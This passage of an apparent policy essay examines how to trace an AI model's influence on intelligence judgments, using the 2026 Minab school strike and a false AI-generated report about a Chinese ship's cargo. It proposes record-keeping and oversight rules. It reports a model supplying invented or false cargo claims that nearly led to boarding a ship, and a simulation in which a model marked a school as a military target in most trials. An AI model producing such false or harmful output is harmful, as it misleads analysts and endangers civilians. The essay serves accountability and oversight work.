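| Reruns without the shipping records | The model calls closure likely in 30 of 100 runs instead of 80 |
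| Asking the analyst | The photograph mattered most |

Some of these results seem to contradict each other because the methods use different information and measure different things. The but-for test shows no effect because it is based on an account in which the photograph or the cable would have convinced this analyst without the model. The bounds on the probability of necessity don't use that account, so they include the possibility that the analyst was one of those who needed the model. They are also less certain than they look, because with only 20 analysts in each group, the 15-point difference could easily be chance. The degree of responsibility is based on the same account as the but-for test, but it depends on how many other sources would have to be removed before the model mattered. The entropy ratio describes the analyst's habits over 100 other questions, and the reruns show only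 how the model reached its answer.

Then the inquiry checks the computer log and finds that the photograph and the cable arrived an hour after the analyst submitted the judgment. The analyst had honestly misremembered them as reasons for it. On the evidence available at the time, the analyst had been at 40 percent until the model answered, so the model now very probably passes the but-for test. If it does, it is a cause under both versions of actual causation, and its degree of responsibility rises from 1/3 to 1.

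The inquiry also has to repeat the re-analysis, because the 40 analysts read a photograph and a cable that the original analyst hadn't seen. Until it does, the bounds of 0.25 and 0.92 don't apply to this judgment. The entropy ratio and the reruns stay the same, because neither depends on when the photograph and the cable arrived.

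## Records and rules for holding people to account

The fictional inquiry into the strait report reversed its finding about the model's role in the judgment because of a computer log. No such log is public for the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and people still disagree about what AI contributed to it.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The strike came on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ slightly. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says Maven combines data, identifies priority targets and helps choose the weapons. Maven contains much more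 than a language model, and choosing targets is different from writing finished intelligence, but in both cases investigators have to work out what the software changed.

The Pentagon has investigated the strike without publishing its findings, so the fullest accounts come from officials who described them to reporters. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, cites Bloomberg's report that the school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Years before the strike, satellite images showed a playground, and walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the compound. Some analysts noticed, but nobody updated the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The officials also blamed rushed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to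 pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the two central failures were that colleagues missed an analyst's note about the site and that the military's computer systems didn't exchange data.

Accounts conflict on what part AI played in the school strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* rejects early speculation about AI, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing targets. But Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Decoder also cites earlier reports that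 Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

*Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that the US government disclosed in a legal brief that the Pentagon uses xAI's model Grok in Maven for operations against Iran. Claude may therefore not have been the only candidate, but the disclosure doesn't establish which model, if any, handled the entry for the school.

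Some of these statements are compatible. If the database listed a school as a military facility, software working as designed could have recommended bombing it. Palantir could then be right that its software didn't malfunction, and Bloomberg could be right that Maven recommended the site.

### Which records would settle the question

Without AI, planners would probably still have made the mistake that led to the strike if they had worked from the same database at the same pace, but they might have avoided it if they had been forced to work more slowly. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that each target is legitimate.

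Suppose 20 officers each spend ten hours reviewing targets. If software produces 1,000 targets, they have 12 minutes for each, compared with two hours if planners working by hand produce 100. Two hours is long enough to compare old and new satellite pictures. The software might contribute to a mistake just by producing so many recommendations, even if each one accurately reflects the database.

People can make such mistakes without AI. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. An investigator therefore can't assume that planners without Maven would have spared the school.

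Five sets of records would answer most of the open questions about Minab:

- The history of the database entry, including who last confirmed it and where the analyst's note went. This would show whether the error existed before any AI handled the entry.
- Target lists from before the war. If planners had already chosen the site without Maven, the software wasn't needed to nominate it.
- Maven's log for the site, with the component or model involved, the data it used and the priority it assigned.
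- The review log, including which images the officers opened, how old those images were, how long the officers looked at them, and how many other targets they had to check that day.
- The file that the approving commander saw, including any warnings.

Measurements of AI's skill can't replace these records. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures measure object recognition, but the known error at Minab was an outdated database entry. *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (International Business Times UK, 2026) describes a simulation by the testing company Vals AI in which a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in about 70 percent of trials. That is a good reason to worry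 about using the newer model for targeting, but it isn't evidence of what an earlier model did in February.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

Another case from 2026 is closer to ordinary intelligence analysis. That spring, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst at a special operations command had used AI to work out what was on board, and the AI had given a false answer. The military sent up aircraft and was preparing to board the ship before anyone found that the report was wrong, according to *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026), which cites CNN. One source told CNN that it "almost started a war".

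The account relies on unnamed sources, but if it is right, the model's output changed the analyst's judgment, the report and the military's plans. Several explanations are still possible. The analyst may have asked a leading question, such as which nuclear parts the ship was carrying. The model may have invented the cargo or repeated a false document. A reviewer may have checked the claim badly or not at all.

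Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Better training could help with leading questions, while a model that invents cargoes needs replacing or closer checking. Without the prompt, the documents and the drafts, the agency would have to guess which problem to fix.

### A minimum record

The unanswered questions in these two cases suggest a minimum record for any important judgment made with a model's help.

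| What the agency keeps | What an investigator can infer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's view before consulting the model | How far the analyst moved afterwards | Software may already have chosen what the analyst read |
| Prompts | Whether the analyst hinted at an answer or excluded alternatives | The analyst's reasons for asking may be missing |
| Model version, settings and standing instructions | Whether a rerun is a fair test of the original answer | The company may have withdrawn that version |
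| Retrieved documents and their ranking | What evidence the model used and what it left out | An analyst may not have opened a document that ranked high |
| Outputs, including rejected ones | Whether a claim first appeared in the model's answer | The analyst may have known it already |
| The analyst's edits | What the analyst corrected, added or removed | Unchanged text may be carefully checked or simply pasted |
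| Reviewers' changes | Whether review reduced or increased the model's effect | Reviewers may have used a model too |
| What the decision-maker saw | Whether the changed judgment could have affected the decision | The decision-maker may not have read it |

Every item in the record needs a timestamp, because otherwise an analyst can misremember later evidence as a reason for an earlier judgment, as in the strait inquiry.

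The items are much more informative together. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of closure at 40 percent, the model's estimate is 70, and the analyst moves to 60. A reviewer cuts this to 50, and the finished report describes closure as a "roughly even chance". The official sends escorts because the chance is above the 40 percent threshold for doing so.

An investigator who had only the model's answer of 70 and the finished report's 50 might conclude that people had resisted the model. With the analyst's first view and the reviewer's change, the investigator would see that the analyst moved 20 points towards the model, from 40 to 60, and the reviewer reversed half of that. The remaining 10 points probably changed the decision, although the analyst might have moved without the model too. The record provides evidence for estimating the model's part in a judgment, but the estimation methods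 are still needed.

The ranking of documents matters most when a model influences an analyst by leaving something out. If colleagues miss a note like the one about Minab, a record of the documents they opened won't show why. For each question, an agency can store a list of document identifiers instead of copying the whole archive. A list of 10,000 identifiers, at 50 bytes each, takes up half a megabyte. But the agency has to preserve old versions of the documents, because someone may correct a database entry after a disaster.

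Recording the analyst's first view is harder. Analysts in a hurry might enter 50 percent for everything to get to the model. Others use a model from the start to find documents. Their record should include this, and their last published judgment on the subject could serve as a rough substitute for an unaided view.

Asking analysts for a first view may also change their final one, because people who have committed to a number may be reluctant to abandon it. That reluctance might protect them from a bad model or stop them from learning from a good one. An agency could test whether asking for a first view helps or hurts accuracy by requiring one for a random half of questions, then comparing the final judgments in the two halves.

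### What American rules cover

Existing American rules cover parts of this record. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets tradecraft standards for analysts, and Directive 206 requires analytic reports to cite their sources and describe factors that affect the sources' quality.

Proper citations might have stopped the report about the Chinese ship. If the model had invented the cargo, the analyst would have had no document to cite. But citations wouldn't show that a model had misjudged a real document's importance or left out a better one. Readers also can't tell from citations whether the analyst found a document before or after asking the model.

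In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security alongside a presidential memorandum. The framework prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they gave readers enough warning to know that it was. For uses it classed as high-impact, it also required testing, training for operators and safeguards against relying too much on AI.

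The word "solely" leaves a large gap in the warning rule. The rule would cover the report that the CIA generated without a human author, if accounts of full autonomy are right. It wouldn't clearly cover the report on the Chinese ship, which a human analyst produced using false information from AI. An agency could avoid the warning by having an analyst make small changes to a machine-written report, even if the main judgment stayed the same.

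The framework also has a weak legal basis. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the memorandum, and told officials to review the policies made under it. Officials could then suspend, revise or withdraw those policies without a vote in Congress. A requirement to keep records would be more likely to survive a change of president if it were written into a statute.

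Congress sets rules for the agencies in its intelligence authorisation acts. The AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, deal mainly with how agencies acquire, share and evaluate AI systems. But an agency can evaluate a system thoroughly and still be unable to reconstruct what that system contributed to a particular report. The next act could require agencies to keep the minimum record for key judgments and to give inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees access to it.

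The Pentagon's separate directive on autonomy in weapon systems, 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Software that only recommends a target to a person may affect who dies just as much, but it largely falls outside the directive because it doesn't select and attack the target itself.

### British oversight and telling the reader

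Britain divides oversight among several bodies. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner reviews how agencies use intrusive powers such as interception, and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines their policies, spending and operations. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an official in the Cabinet Office, sets standards for analysis. The Commissioner might find that an agency collected every intercept lawfully, but that finding wouldn't show whether a model had ranked the most important one so low that no analyst read it.

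In 2024, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published a report on how to convey AI-related uncertainty to senior decision-makers. It recommended keeping the assessment itself clear to people without technical training and giving details of the system's performance and limits to those who ask. It also recommended training for decision-makers, a formal accreditation programme for AI systems, and short briefings before high-stakes decisions that depend heavily on AI-enriched intelligence.

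Disclosing a model's role in layers suits a minister with ten minutes to read a report. The first layer should mention any substantial influence, because a minister who doesn't know that a model influenced the main judgment has no reason to ask for the second. The second layer should cover more than the system's general accuracy, because a model with an excellent record may have relied on one bad document this time.

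A warning on every report that AI "assisted" the analysis wouldn't help much either. Once every analyst uses AI, every report would carry the same warning, whether the model had corrected punctuation or supplied the conclusion. In the strait example, a more useful note would be: "The analyst raised the estimate from 40 to 60 percent after reading a model's answer based on shipping records. Nobody has confirmed those records." The official could then ask someone to confirm the records.

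Disclosure can also mislead. A reassuring line about accreditation could sway ministers, much as the label "extensively tested" swayed the cadets in Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment. Agencies could test several wordings by giving officials the same reports with different notes and comparing their decisions. Some of the reports would need to contain mistakes that the officials ought to question.

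### Causing a judgment and answering for it

Noah Sylvia of the British defence institute RUSI, quoted by RTÉ, considers legal and moral accountability the big question about AI in war. Accountability is difficult partly because the person who has to answer for a judgment may have contributed little to it.

Knowing who approved a strike doesn't reveal how much software influenced it, yet much of the public defence of AI in the Iran war concerns who made the final decision. In Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, a Palantir executive assures the BBC that a human always makes it, and EconoTimes reports that retired general David Petraeus believes a human did so at Minab. They may well be right, but a human can make the final decision on a target that software chose, using a summary that software wrote, in too little time to check either one.

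The official who signed a report may still have to answer for a judgment that a model largely determined, just as a minister answers for a department's mistakes. Signing means accepting a duty to make sure the work is sound, and an official who approves a report without reading it has failed in that duty.

Requiring a signature gives a court, a parliamentary committee or a bereaved family an official to question, and gives a superior someone to discipline or dismiss. None of this works on a model. An official who expects questions also has a reason to look for mistakes before signing. Without a named person, everyone involved can blame the software. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* warns that AI is already becoming the focus when things go wrong, even without evidence that anyone used it.

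But the person who signs can be blamed for a decision they had no real control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. By taking the blame, they protect the system and its designers. An officer is in this position when they have 12 minutes per target, no recent satellite picture and a commander waiting for the list.

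An agency can check whether the officers who sign recommendations have real control over them. Officers need enough time, access to the underlying evidence, and the authority to refuse without damaging their careers. The refusal rate is also a clue. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and officers reject only ten, they have signed at least 40 wrong ones. Agencies rarely know how many recommendations are wrong, but they can put known errors into exercises and count how many the officers catch.

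If officers catch few of the errors, punishing whoever signed off on the latest one won't fix the problem. The managers who set the pace should answer for the lack of time, and whoever approved the software should answer for how well the agency tested it. At Minab, the analyst who noticed the changes seems to have done part of the job well. The people responsible for the database, the connections between systems, the pace of the strikes and the final approval may each be accountable for different things.

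Dividing responsibility this way might leave nobody answering for the strike, if a dozen people each answer for only a small part. It would be better to keep one signer who answers for the whole decision, and to hold the others responsible for their own duties as well. If the signer had too little time or evidence, investigators could then treat that as a defence, and as a charge against whoever caused it.

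Training signers to be sceptical is a weaker remedy than giving them time. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* rightly argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations, but an analyst who doubts a recommendation still needs time and other evidence to check it. Larry Lewis, a former US adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. Such checks require a record of the answer.

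### Burden, secrecy and defensive writing

Software can automatically save most of the eight kinds of record kept for every judgment, including prompts, outputs, versions, rankings and edits. The main extra work for analysts, who already complain about paperwork, is recording a first view. If that takes two minutes for each of a report's five key judgments, it adds ten minutes to work that often lasts days. Agencies could require a first view only for key judgments in finished intelligence, and drop the requirement for urgent warnings while still saving the other records.

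The security objection is stronger. A complete set of an agency's prompts would reveal what its analysts don't know, which governments worry them and which secret sources they trust. It might be more valuable to a foreign spy than the finished reports. Agencies could reduce the risk by classifying each record as highly as the most sensitive document it draws on, storing references to documents instead of copies, and logging everyone who opens a record. They could also delete records of routine work after a few years. They have to keep records behind major decisions longer, since it can take decades to learn whether a judgment about a secret was right.

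Records may also change how people write. Analysts who expect an investigator to read every prompt may avoid asking the model for the best argument against a draft, because ignoring that argument would look bad if it turned out to be right. They might also hedge every judgment or move the conversation to a private chatbot. More hedging would be a loss, since the Canadian analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes scored were already underconfident.

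Aviation offers a partial solution. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and American regulators usually waive penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. An intelligence agency could likewise bar managers from using the records in performance reviews and open them only for research or a formal inquiry, though it couldn't promise complete protection when people have died. To test whether the records make analysts more timid, the agency could introduce them office by office in random order and compare analysts' stated probabilities with what happened.

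Control of the records is a harder problem. In March, investigators began looking into the Minab strike and interviewed the service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review. Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them by November 26, almost nine months after the strike.

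Even a perfect record does little good if only the organisation under investigation can read it. Much of the Minab file has to stay secret, but an inspector general or congressional committee with security clearance could read it without making it public. The agency shouldn't be able to edit or delete the file, or decide when the inspectors may see it. Anthropic can't act as the inspector, since its chief executive didn't know what Claude had done.
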